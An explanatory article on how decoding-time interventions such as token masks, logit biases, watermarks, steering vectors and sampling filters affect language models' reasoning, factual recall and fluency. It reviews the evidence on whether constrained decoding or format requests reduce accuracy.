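# How decoding-time interventions affect reasoning, factual recall and fluency in language models

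## What does a decoding-time intervention change?

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every unit of text that could come next. Other software, the decoder, picks one unit according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A decoding-time intervention is any change to this process that doesn't alter the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Companies use these interventions to force answers into a format that other programs can read, to mark text as machine-made, and to control how much answers vary. Researchers also use them to make models less toxic.

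Many developers and researchers suspect that decoding-time interventions make a model's reasoning or factual recall worse while the prose still reads well. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe one version of this suspicion, about forced formats, as a common assumption and report evidence against it. Whether the suspicion holds for interventions in general depends partly on how each kind changes the token probabilities, which varies widely.

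### From a text to the next token

Models read and produce text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. According to *Advanced usage*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, a token averages about four characters in English, and "ChatGPT is great!" is six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, has tens of thousands of entries.

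Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the steps from a text to the next token. The network first condenses the whole text so far into one list of numbers, usually a few thousand of them, called the hidden state (h). Every token v in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, u(v). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's raw score, its logit:

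z(v) = h · u(v)

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperature T = 1, the formula gives the model's own next-token distribution. Raising T shrinks the gaps and flattens the distribution, and lowering it does the opposite.

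At each step, the model produces a probability distribution over tokens, and the decoder picks one. Greedy choice takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one per token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.45, the dart still lands on another token's piece more than half the time. Greedy choice tends to produce flat text that falls into loops, and conversational systems sample instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature in their programming interfaces to 1.0.

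The chosen token is then added to the text, and the network computes a new hidden state from the longer text. An intervention can therefore affect a token either by changing that token's own score or by changing an earlier token, so that the model continues a different text.

### Fluent text and correct text

Fluency means that a text is grammatical, readable and free of repetition or gibberish, whatever its truth. Factual recall means stating a fact correctly, either from the model's training or from a document that the user has supplied. A schematic case from Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, a study of watermarks, shows how the two can part. The supplied document gives the date of a meeting as May 12. The watermark, a keyed change to token choice that lets software recognise machine-made text later, first tips the wording from "meeting" to "session", which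 does no harm in itself. But the model now attends less to the date in the document, the watermark also shifts the scores of the candidate dates, and the answer comes out as:

*The session is on May 21.*

A false sentence can look normal, and training does not directly guard against it. Aboulalaâ points out that the training objective rewards a model for predicting text and has no term that refers to the world. A high-probability continuation is typical, and typical continuations are often but not always true.

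In multi-step reasoning, a model reaches an answer through intermediate steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Models mostly do this by chain of thought, writing out the steps before the answer so that each step becomes input for the next. Some write the steps in the visible reply and others in a hidden trace before it. These chains are long enough that an intervention applied at every token acts a few hundred times before the answer appears. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) ran open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on two standard tests. The median response was 212 tokens long on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 398 on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test.

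### Four families of intervention

**Masks.** A mask sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, then

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w) for v in A, with the sum over A, and p′(v) = 0 otherwise.

Constrained decoding works this way, with a format or grammar determining which tokens are in the allowed set A. In an example from Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs*, the model turns a would-be customer's email into a record with four fixed fields: name, address, the plan the customer wants, and whether the customer asked for a demonstration. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the software recalculates the valid tokens after each token, so the allowed set changes as the text grows. In JSON, a common data format, an opening brace is valid at the start of a record but not halfway through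 a field name. OpenAI also warns that a valid record can still contain errors, such as a wrong step in a mathematical solution.

**Additive biases.** Here the software adds an amount to the logits of chosen tokens, or subtracts one:

z′(v) = z(v) + b(v)

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any unchanged token by exp(b) at temperature 1. OpenAI lets developers set b anywhere from −100 to 100 for some of its models. If b is −100 for "pot", a model continuing "To make soup, you'll need a" may choose "saucepan" instead. Repetition penalties also change logits. OpenAI's version subtracts one amount from a token's logit for each time the token has already occurred, and a further fixed amount if it has occurred at all.

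Many watermarks are additive too. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) add a constant to the logits of a keyed subset of the vocabulary that changes from token to token. They point out that this bias barely affects the probability of a near-certain token, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but has a large effect when several tokens are plausible. For example, if a bias of 2 is added to the logits of every token except the model's preferred one, the preferred token's probability falls from 99.9% to 99.3%, or from 50% to 12%. Some other watermarks use the key to determine the random draw and leave the distribution unchanged on average over keys. These are not strictly biases, but they can also change which token is chosen.

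**Steering vectors.** A steering vector s is a direction that the software adds, with strength α, to the model's internal activations:

h′ = h + αs

Steering affects the probabilities indirectly. If the vector is added at the very end of the network, with no rescaling afterwards, the logit of each token v changes by α(s · u(v)). This shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary at once, and nobody sets the amounts individually. Engineers usually add the vector at an earlier layer, and no short formula describes how the remaining layers transform it. One typical use is reducing toxicity. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports an experiment with this aim on Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, in which the text became more repetitive and less natural as a larger share of the tokens was steered. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, puts steering in a separate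 category from decoding. It counts as a decoding-time intervention here because it acts during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

**Sampling filters.** A filter discards unlikely tokens before one is drawn. The formula is the same as for a mask, but the set A now depends on the probabilities rather than on a format. For example, top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p. Filters are usually used to keep long texts coherent. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of drawing at least one of them over 500 tokens is then 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is almost 1, and all the text after that token has to continue from it.

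The usual filters always keep the most probable token. Under greedy decoding, neither they nor the temperature can change the output, but masks, biases and steering vectors can. Users also have less control over filters than they used to. Anthropic, for example, tells users of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, to leave out the temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

### The same distribution under each family

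In this simplified example, a model is partway through a word problem and has to continue the sentence "The train leaves at 3 p.m. and the trip takes 4 hours, so it arrives at". The only possible next tokens, with made-up logits in parentheses, are "7" (4), "8" (3), "seven" (2), "noon" (1) and "purple" (0). Both "7" and "seven" make the sentence true, and every token except "purple" makes it readable. The table gives probabilities as rounded percentages, at temperature 1 unless otherwise noted.

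| Intervention | "7" | "seven" | "8" | "noon" | "purple" | True | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 8.6 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 72.3 | 98.8 |
| Mask: digits only | 73.1 | 0 | 26.9 | 0 | 0 | 73.1 | 100 |
| Mask: words only | 0 | 66.5 | 0 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 66.5 | 91.0 |
| Bias: +2 on "8" and "noon" | 23.6 | 3.2 | 64.1 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 26.8 | 99.6 |
| Steering: digits −1, words +1 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 4.7 | 69.7 | 95.3 |
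| Filter: top-p with p = 0.9 | 66.5 | 9.0 | 24.5 | 0 | 0 | 75.5 | 100 |
| Temperature 2 | 42.9 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 58.6 | 94.2 |

For the steering row, we assume a vector for spelled-out, formal prose, a strength of α = 2, and s · u(v) equal to −0.5 for the digits and +0.5 for the words.

The bias row is a small example of the suspected effect. The chance of a true sentence drops from 72% to 27%, while the chance of a readable one rises slightly. The drop is partly bad luck, because a watermark picks its favoured tokens without regard to meaning. If the key had favoured "7" and "noon", the chance of a true sentence would have risen to 91%.

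Other rows show very different results. The digits-only mask hardly changes the odds of a right answer. The words-only mask removes the model's first choice and lowers readability slightly more than truth, because part of the freed probability goes to "purple". The filter improves both truth and readability. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers truth by about 14 points and readability by under 5. That gap does not support the suspicion, because a text with a nonsense word in every seventeen tokens is not fluent.

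Different logits would give different winners, so arithmetic of this kind cannot settle the matter. It does show that each outcome is possible.

### The claim under test

The claim has two parts:

1. Under the same intervention, at the same strength, multi-step reasoning and factual recall lose more than fluency does.
2. This holds for all four families: masks, additive biases, steering vectors and sampling filters.

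Ye and colleagues come close to asserting the first part of the claim for the effect of watermarks on factual recall. They tested six methods on questions whose answers were in the supplied text, found lower factual accuracy with every one, and report that the watermarked text can stay fluent. The second part is a much stronger claim, and early evidence gives reason to doubt it. When La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, six of thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. The losses came from responses that ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, rather than from an increase in clearly stated wrong answers. In the model that lost the most, all the cut-off responses that La Rosa checked at the higher temperature had degenerated, so fluency had failed along with reasoning.

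*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared models that were only asked for a format with models that also had a mask enforcing it. In the open-weight models tested, the request alone accounted for most of the lost accuracy. A drop in accuracy under constrained decoding is therefore evidence that the mask reduces accuracy only if it is larger than the drop from the same prompt without the mask.

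## How can harm to reasoning be compared with harm to fluency?

Researchers usually measure reasoning by checking final answers and fluency by scoring prose. These scores have different units, so if an intervention lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points and raises perplexity from 4 to 5, those numbers alone don't show which loss is larger. Both kinds of score also miss some real damage and indicate some damage that didn't occur.

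### Scoring answers

In exact-match scoring, software looks for the final answer in the model's reply, often by searching for a phrase specified in the prompt, such as "Final answer:". It then compares what it finds with a reference answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and accuracy is the average score over all problems. The reasoning isn't scored, so a correct answer that follows a bad argument still scores 1.

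Both steps can also reject correct answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-based scoring, with somewhat looser matching than exact match, on 36 open-weight models. It compared the results with the verdicts of a judge model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics, the rules understated the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3 70B by 30 points, almost entirely because the software could not find the answer. On questions about a supplied passage, the rules understated the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3 27B by 29 points. The software found the model's answers, but they did not match the references closely enough, often because they were too wordy.

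An intervention that changes a model's wording can lower its score without making its answers worse. For example, a model steered towards formal prose might end with "the result is therefore seven" when the scoring software searches for "Final answer: 7". A mask that enforces the answer format can also raise the score without improving the reasoning.

Some replies contain no answer. In *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026), most failures to extract an answer on MATH, a set of competition problems, came from replies that lacked the requested final answer, and few came from software faults. Studies count such replies differently. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records them separately but treats them as incorrect when computing accuracy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice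 tests, substitutes a random choice.

The measured harm to reasoning can depend on how unanswered questions are scored. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with ten options each and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Under an intervention, it gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and the other 25 replies reach the length limit without an answer. Accuracy falls to 60% if those 25 count as wrong, but stays at 80% if they are excluded.

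| Treatment of missing answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as incorrect | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Leave out | 80% | 80% | none |
| Replace with a random guess | 80% | 62.5% | 17.5 points |

None of these figures shows that the model stated fewer wrong answers than before. This matters because a reply without an answer may also have lost its fluency, as La Rosa found at high temperatures. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* found that 22% of the unreadable replies it inspected were pathological output such as endless repetition, while 47% gave several contradictory answers.

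Sometimes the length limit is too low. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that lowering the limit reduced the accuracy of three reasoning models. An intervention that only makes a model wordier could therefore look harmful under a low limit but harmless under a high one.

### Scoring prose

The most common automatic score for prose is perplexity. A scoring model reads the text and gives each token a probability pᵢ based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

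perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

The quantity −ln pᵢ is the surprise at token i. A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Many studies treat lower perplexity as a sign of better prose.

Predictable text isn't always good text, however. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) took passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each twelve times. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. Removing the final punctuation mark hardly bothers a reader, but it raised average perplexity from 169 to 280 in a slightly different sample.

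In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) show why this happens. A generator gets the best possible score by always producing the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. They also built an untrained generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in a fixed order. Its output was gibberish but had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and slightly better than a trained model's 20.7.

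Perplexity can thus improve when an intervention drives a model into loops, and it can get worse when readers would notice little. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, tested a watermark that adds 6 to the logits of half the vocabulary at each step, which multiplies those tokens' odds against the other half by about 400. Median perplexity rose from 4.22 to 9.58. Yet in a separate test on 200-token product reviews and social media posts, a judge model preferred the watermarked text in 54% of pairs and the ordinary text in 43%. This comparison was confounded because the ordinary text was sampled and the watermarked text was decoded greedily. Also, the judge rated how much the text resembled a real person's post, which is not quite the same as fluency.

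A simpler measure is the repetition rate. Janas and colleagues used a version that gives the share of three-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. "The cat sat on the cat sat on" has six such sequences, four of them distinct, so its rate is 1 − 4/6, or 33%. Measures like this detect the loops that perplexity misses, but they can also give good scores to other kinds of nonsense. For example, Franca and Tong's list of common tokens scored higher than real web text on a standard measure of word variety.

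A person or a judge model can also rate the prose directly, but the ratings depend heavily on the instructions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructed its judge to ignore factual accuracy and, if a text was cut off, to judge only the visible part. This is a sensible way to isolate fluency, but a solution cut off halfway can then get full marks for fluency and zero for accuracy.

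Ratings of overall quality mix harm to reasoning with harm to fluency, because raters notice some factual errors and miss others. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured assertive text. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in good answers, including changed digits and wrong sums. Judge models of the time missed more than half of these errors on average, though they did better with a reference answer.

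Judges have improved since then. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 judge models, found that their once-large preference for longer answers had nearly vanished. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave three recent models the source passages and asked them to check answers for errors. The models flagged 78% to 91% of the answers that repeated a planted falsehood. Judges still miss many subtler changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven judges changed their verdict on only 32% of small edits that made a scientific claim go further beyond its evidence, for example by turning "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". A study that measures accuracy using a judge with no reference answers is therefore likely to understate the harm to reasoning.

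### One wrong digit

Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution with a perplexity of 4.00. The digit that determines the answer had a probability of 0.9, but an intervention replaces it with a wrong digit whose probability was 0.05. For simplicity, every other token keeps its probability. The total surprise rises by

ln(0.9/0.05) = ln 18 ≈ 2.89

and the average by 2.89/200, or about 0.014. Perplexity goes from 4.00 to 4.00 × exp(0.014), about 4.06. Accuracy on this problem goes from 1 to 0. It would take about 48 substitutions of this size to double the perplexity.

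The solution is as readable as before and its answer is wrong, but this doesn't show that the intervention harms reasoning more than fluency. It changed one token, and accuracy depends entirely on that token, while perplexity averages it with 199 others. If the intervention had instead replaced "are" with "is", at the same two probabilities, perplexity would again have risen by only 0.06 and the answer would have stayed correct. Part of any reported gap between harm to reasoning and harm to fluency may therefore come from how the two are measured.

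*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a wide class of language models. If a model can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence of zeros and ones, then for every large enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. The paper tests this on Gemma 3 4B with a string of zeros and a second string that differs only in its last digit. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the second one correctly collapsed.

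One remedy is to measure perplexity only on the tokens that matter. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does this using pairs of texts that differ in a few pivotal tokens. In the digit example, the perplexity of the pivotal token alone rises from 1.1 to 20. Another remedy is to make the fluency score all-or-nothing too, by counting the share of texts with no garbled or ungrammatical sentences, so that a single error fails a text just as it fails an arithmetic answer.

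### Floors, ceilings and exposure

An intervention can't lower a score that is already at the bottom of its range. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, for example, a small base model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, solved none of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The floor is higher on a multiple-choice test, because guessing among ten options gives 10%.

Damage can also be hard to detect when a model scores near the maximum on a test. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but 52% on AIME 2024. A mild loss of ability might barely show on the first test and be obvious on the second. Fluency ratings are often near the maximum because most models write grammatical prose. Comparing such ratings with scores on a hard mathematics test is therefore likely to show reasoning failing first, whatever the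 intervention does.

Chance can also produce large gaps. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on small tests like this had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when they changed only the random seed.

The comparison also depends on how many tokens the intervention can affect. A multiple-choice test that asks only for a letter has one such token, while a chain of thought or an essay has hundreds. Comparing a one-letter reasoning test with a 200-token essay would probably make reasoning look more robust than it is. In one steering experiment, scores on a one-token test did not reflect the strength of the steering at all.

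### What a fair comparison needs

Five conditions remove most of these problems:

1. The prompt is the same with and without the intervention. Otherwise the effect of the prompt, such as a request for a format, gets added to the effect of the decoder.
2. The outputs are paired. The model answers the same problems in both conditions, and the researchers count answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Accuracy and fluency come from the same outputs.
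3. The intervention runs at several strengths, so that it's possible to see which score falls first and whether either one is stuck at a floor or ceiling.
4. Different interventions are compared at equal behavioural effect.
5. "Finished but wrong" and "never finished" are separate counts.

Pairing matters because some outputs are harder to judge than others. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, all three judges did worst on the answers written by Grok, xAI's model. An unpaired comparison would have mixed the judges' leniency with the difficulty of the answers each one received.

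Comparing interventions at equal behavioural effect means adjusting each one until it changes the target behaviour by the same amount, then measuring the harm. Matching their strength settings isn't enough, because a logit bias of 4 and a steering strength of 4 are on different scales, and even two steering vectors can differ greatly at the same strength. Suppose that at strength 4 vector A halves the number of toxic replies and lowers accuracy by 3 points, while vector B removes a tenth of them and lowers accuracy by 1 point. If B has to run at strength 12 to halve the toxic replies, and then lowers accuracy by 8 points, A is the better choice for anyone who wants that reduction, even though B does less harm at strength 4. Chen and colleagues prove the equivalent point for judge models, showing that a judge can catch more errors than another at one pair of settings and still be worse at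 every matched setting.

The effect to match depends on the intervention's purpose. Watermarks could be matched on detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and sampling filters on the variety of their outputs. A mask has no strength to adjust, so it is most naturally compared with other methods that produce the same share of valid records. Matching matters less for the first part of the claim, which concerns two scores under one intervention, than for the second, which extends the claim to all four families.

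### How often studies meet these conditions

No survey seems to have counted this for decoding-time interventions. The nearest evidence comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who listed how the developers of 21 open-weight reasoning models tested them on AIME 2024. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on a test this small. Of the 20 models with a stated number of runs, 8 had fewer than ten, including 3 with only one.

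Studies of interventions often meet some of the conditions. Lee and colleagues kept the prompt fixed while adding a mask, and La Rosa separated unfinished replies from wrong ones. Janas and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether their watermark could be read back. They tested text quality at a single strength and did not measure accuracy.

One of the paper's examples continues a passage about "The Bourgeois Blues", a song by the American singer Lead Belly. The watermarked continuation reads smoothly but contains the false claim that Lead Belly wrote another song in the 1860s, decades before he was born. The error may have come from the watermark, or Llama 2 7B, the fairly weak model that generated the text, may have made it anyway. The paper includes no unwatermarked continuation of the same prompt for comparison.

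## Does constrained decoding harm reasoning, or does asking for a format?

In most tests that separate the two, asking for a format lowers accuracy more than enforcing it with a token mask. Masks can still do serious harm, mainly in small models and when they block what the model would otherwise have written. Format requests can also make prose worse, which suggests that the harm isn't limited to reasoning.

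### How a mask changes the odds

A mask rescales the allowed tokens at each step without regard to what the model is likely to write afterwards, and this can change the odds between whole texts. If Z₁ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step 1, Z₂ the total at step 2, and so on, the masked probability of a whole valid text x is

p_mask(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … )

Alternatively, the software could let the model write freely, throw away every invalid text and try again. Valid texts would then appear with probability

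p(x | valid) = p(x) / Σ p(y), with the sum over all valid texts y.

Retrying until the output is valid samples from the model's true distribution over valid texts, because it divides the probability of every valid text by the same number and so preserves their relative odds. Masking can change those odds because the number it divides by depends on the text.

Suppose only two texts are valid, AB and BA. The model starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it writes B only 10% of the time, and after B, it writes A 90% of the time.

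| Method | AB | BA | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Mask | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Retry until valid | 14% | 86% | 0% |

The model is six times as likely to write BA as AB, but with the mask it writes AB more often. Both A and B are legal first tokens, so the mask changes nothing at step 1. Most texts that start with A would have had an illegal second token, but the mask forces all of them to end in B.

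Methods that aim for the true distribution are called grammar-aligned decoding, after a 2024 paper by Kanghee Park and colleagues. Lee and colleagues explain that sampling exactly from that distribution is intractable for real grammars, so these methods approximate it. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2026) uses a separate module to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid text, and reweights the tokens by that estimate. In the example, reweighting with perfect estimates would multiply A's 0.6 by 0.1 and B's 0.4 by 0.9, which gives the correct odds of one to six.

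The distortion is small when the model would have followed the format anyway, because the allowed tokens already hold almost all the probability and every Z is close to 1. It can be large when the prompt doesn't describe the format. The prompt therefore affects how much harm a mask can do, and early experiments often changed the prompt and the mask at the same time.

### The dispute over unequal prompts

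*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate by comparing free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML. It reported a significant decline in reasoning under the format restrictions. In one test, models had to give the last letters of four names, so the correct answer for "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" was "NRDN". Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, got about 70% right in free text and under 10% in JSON.

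In November 2024, .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt examined the recorded data and found that the prompts were not equivalent. The free-text prompt described the form of the answer, while the JSON prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, describing the fields or mentioning JSON. Kurt also objects that "JSON mode" in the original study meant a model trained to write JSON, with no guarantee of valid output, so part of the evidence may not concern masks.

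Kurt then wrote a JSON prompt with a worked example and ran the same model with and without a mask. The model scored 73% on the letter task without the mask and 77% with it. This comparison is fairer, but it is weak evidence that the mask helps. The test has 150 questions, so the difference is about six questions. The mask also required the answer to be exactly four capital letters, which gave the model information about the answer as well as a format. Still, the 60-point gap disappeared once the prompt explained the task properly.

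In 2025, Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect some formats to harm reasoning. They proved that if a grammar allows only finitely many outputs and leaves no room for reasoning, a language model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input.

For example, suppose Bob and some other dancers keep swapping partners, and the model may output only the name of Bob's final partner. A model with 40 layers has 40 rounds of computation to follow the swaps, whether there are 5 of them or 5,000. If the model can write down the pairs after each swap, every token it writes gives it another 40 rounds.

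The theorem is about what the output may contain, so it applies whether a mask keeps the output short or the model does so by following instructions. It doesn't cover a JSON record with a free-text field for reasoning, because that field allows unlimited outputs. It also doesn't show that a model will fail on a four-step word problem.

Banerjee and colleagues' remedy, CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between special delimiters. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) criticize CRANE for relying on the prompt alone to encourage the model to put its final answer between the delimiters.

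### What the request costs and what the mask adds

To measure the two effects separately, Lee and colleagues tested ten models, six of them open-weight, with four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. The reasoning tests were MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The averages for the open-weight models were as follows.

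| Condition | Replies in a valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The accuracy figures include correct answers even when the format is broken, and they are averaged over several versions of the prompt. With the fullest version, which included the grammar and examples, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by 1.6.

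The researchers also checked each of the 72 combinations of model, test and format for a statistically significant loss, and found one in 39. In 36 of those, asking for the format was enough to produce the loss. In the other 3, the loss appeared only when the mask was applied.

The measured loss also depended on the scoring method. On MATH-500, the average loss was 10.1 points with rule-based scoring and 6.6 points with a judge model that compared each answer with the reference. The rule-based figure was higher because the rules missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. The paper reports the lower figure.

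Some losses were much larger than the average of 1.6 points. On MATH-500 in JSON, three of the six open-weight models lost much more with the mask than without it. Averaged over several prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B lost 6.8 points without the mask and 12.7 with it. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B lost 11.9 points without the mask and 22.8 with it. One possible reason is that mathematical notation uses many backslashes, and JSON restricts what can follow a backslash. The mask would then interfere with the mathematical working as well as the JSON structure around it.

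Of the four closed models, only GPT-5 nano, the oldest, lost points on average when asked for a format, dropping 5.2. GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained between 1 and 3 points on average. Most of the gain came from the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have helped the models work through the clues more reliably. None of these three is its company's strongest model, so a model doesn't have to be among the largest to avoid the loss. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the three avoided it because of training on structured output or for some other reason.

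GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on MATH-500 when asked for XML without a mask, but 59.4 points with an XML mask. Under the mask, its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the answer field often held a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The JSON mask caused no loss on the same test. The researchers think it likely that OpenAI trained the model for structured output in JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

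### Writing got worse too

Lee and colleagues also tested whether format requests make prose worse. They asked five models to complete 500 writing tasks in LaTeX, without a decoding mask, and had a judge model rate the prose. Scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The markup itself might have lowered the judge's ratings, so the researchers removed it and had the judge rate the plain text. The losses hardly changed, ranging from 4.0 to 16.1 points.

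For three of these models, the paper also gives the change in accuracy with the same format and kind of prompt, again without a mask. The table compares the writing loss with the average change in accuracy over the three reasoning tests.

| Model | Change in judged writing | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −6.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −13.7 | −5.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −6.8 | −3.5 |

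The two scales differ, but writing scores also fell more in relative terms. Qwen3 8B lost 27% of its free-form writing score and 9% of its free-form accuracy. Writing quality is also broader than fluency, since a grammatical text can be dull or badly organised. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that the harm is mainly to reasoning. LaTeX may simply be an unusual choice for general writing, and this test did not include the other three formats.

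### Room to reason

One explanation for why asking for a format can lower accuracy is that models write shorter replies when they have to fill in a template, and so do less of the reasoning that the answer depends on. This is a milder version of the limit in Banerjee and colleagues' theorem.

Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free-form and formatted replies to the same questions. The formatted reply was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct free-form answers most often became wrong when the formatted reply was much shorter or much longer. At these extremes, more than 40% flipped from right to wrong. The pattern was nearly identical with and without constrained decoding, and the average flip rates were 25.9% and 24.1%, respectively.

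These flip rates overstate the effect of formatting. Each model generated one reply per question at temperature 1, so two free-form runs would also have disagreed on some questions. A large change in length may also be a symptom of confusion rather than the cause of the wrong answer.

Models that can reason in a hidden trace provide better evidence. When they did so, the loss on reasoning tests nearly vanished, even though the prompt still asked for the format. Qwen3 8B, for example, had average losses of 5, 8 and 11 points on the three tests without a hidden trace, but with one it scored 1 or 2 points higher than in free-form replies that also had a trace. The traces were about as long as those for free-form replies, and at most 3% of their sentences mentioned anything to do with formats. The models apparently solved the problem first and dealt with the format later.

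Even with a hidden reasoning trace, four of the five models lost at least 7.9 points on writing when they used LaTeX, and the fifth lost 6.5. Lack of room to reason may therefore explain the lost accuracy without explaining the worse prose.

Another approach is to have the model answer in free text, with no mention of a format, and then convert the answer in a second call. Compared with formatting in a single call, this raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. Some of the benefit probably has nothing to do with formatting, because on GPQA five of the six open-weight models scored higher with two calls than in plain free text. The second call may also have completed or corrected some answers.

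*Thinking Before Constraining* does the same thing in a single call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts the mask. An opening brace is a risky trigger because the model may write one while it is still reasoning, which cuts the reasoning short. Using the token that marks the end of the reply as the trigger almost eliminated this problem. The following accuracies are for Llama 3 8B.

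| Method | GSM8K | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 66.2% | 41.9% |
| Mask from the start | 48.9% | 28.0% |
| Free text, then a larger model reformats | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Free text, then a mask | 77.9% | 70.3% |

The late mask scores much higher than free text because it makes the answer easier to find. It can't have improved the reasoning, which was already complete when the mask was applied. In one of the paper's examples, five dancers swap partners and the question offers five lettered options for Bob's final partner. The free-text reply ends with "Helga", which is correct, but never states a letter. With the late mask, the reasoning is word for word the same, and the reply ends with a record containing the answer "A". Several intermediate steps are wrong in both versions, but they don't affect the score.

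For this model, masking from the start scored lower than free text on both tests. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, masking from the start scored slightly higher on GSM8K (84.2% against 82.7%) and much higher on last letters (39.0% against 9.3%). Again, this is probably largely because answers were hard to extract from the free text.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* also recommends letting the model draft without restrictions, then converting the draft into the required format. So far, researchers largely agree on this remedy but disagree about how much of the harm comes from the mask.

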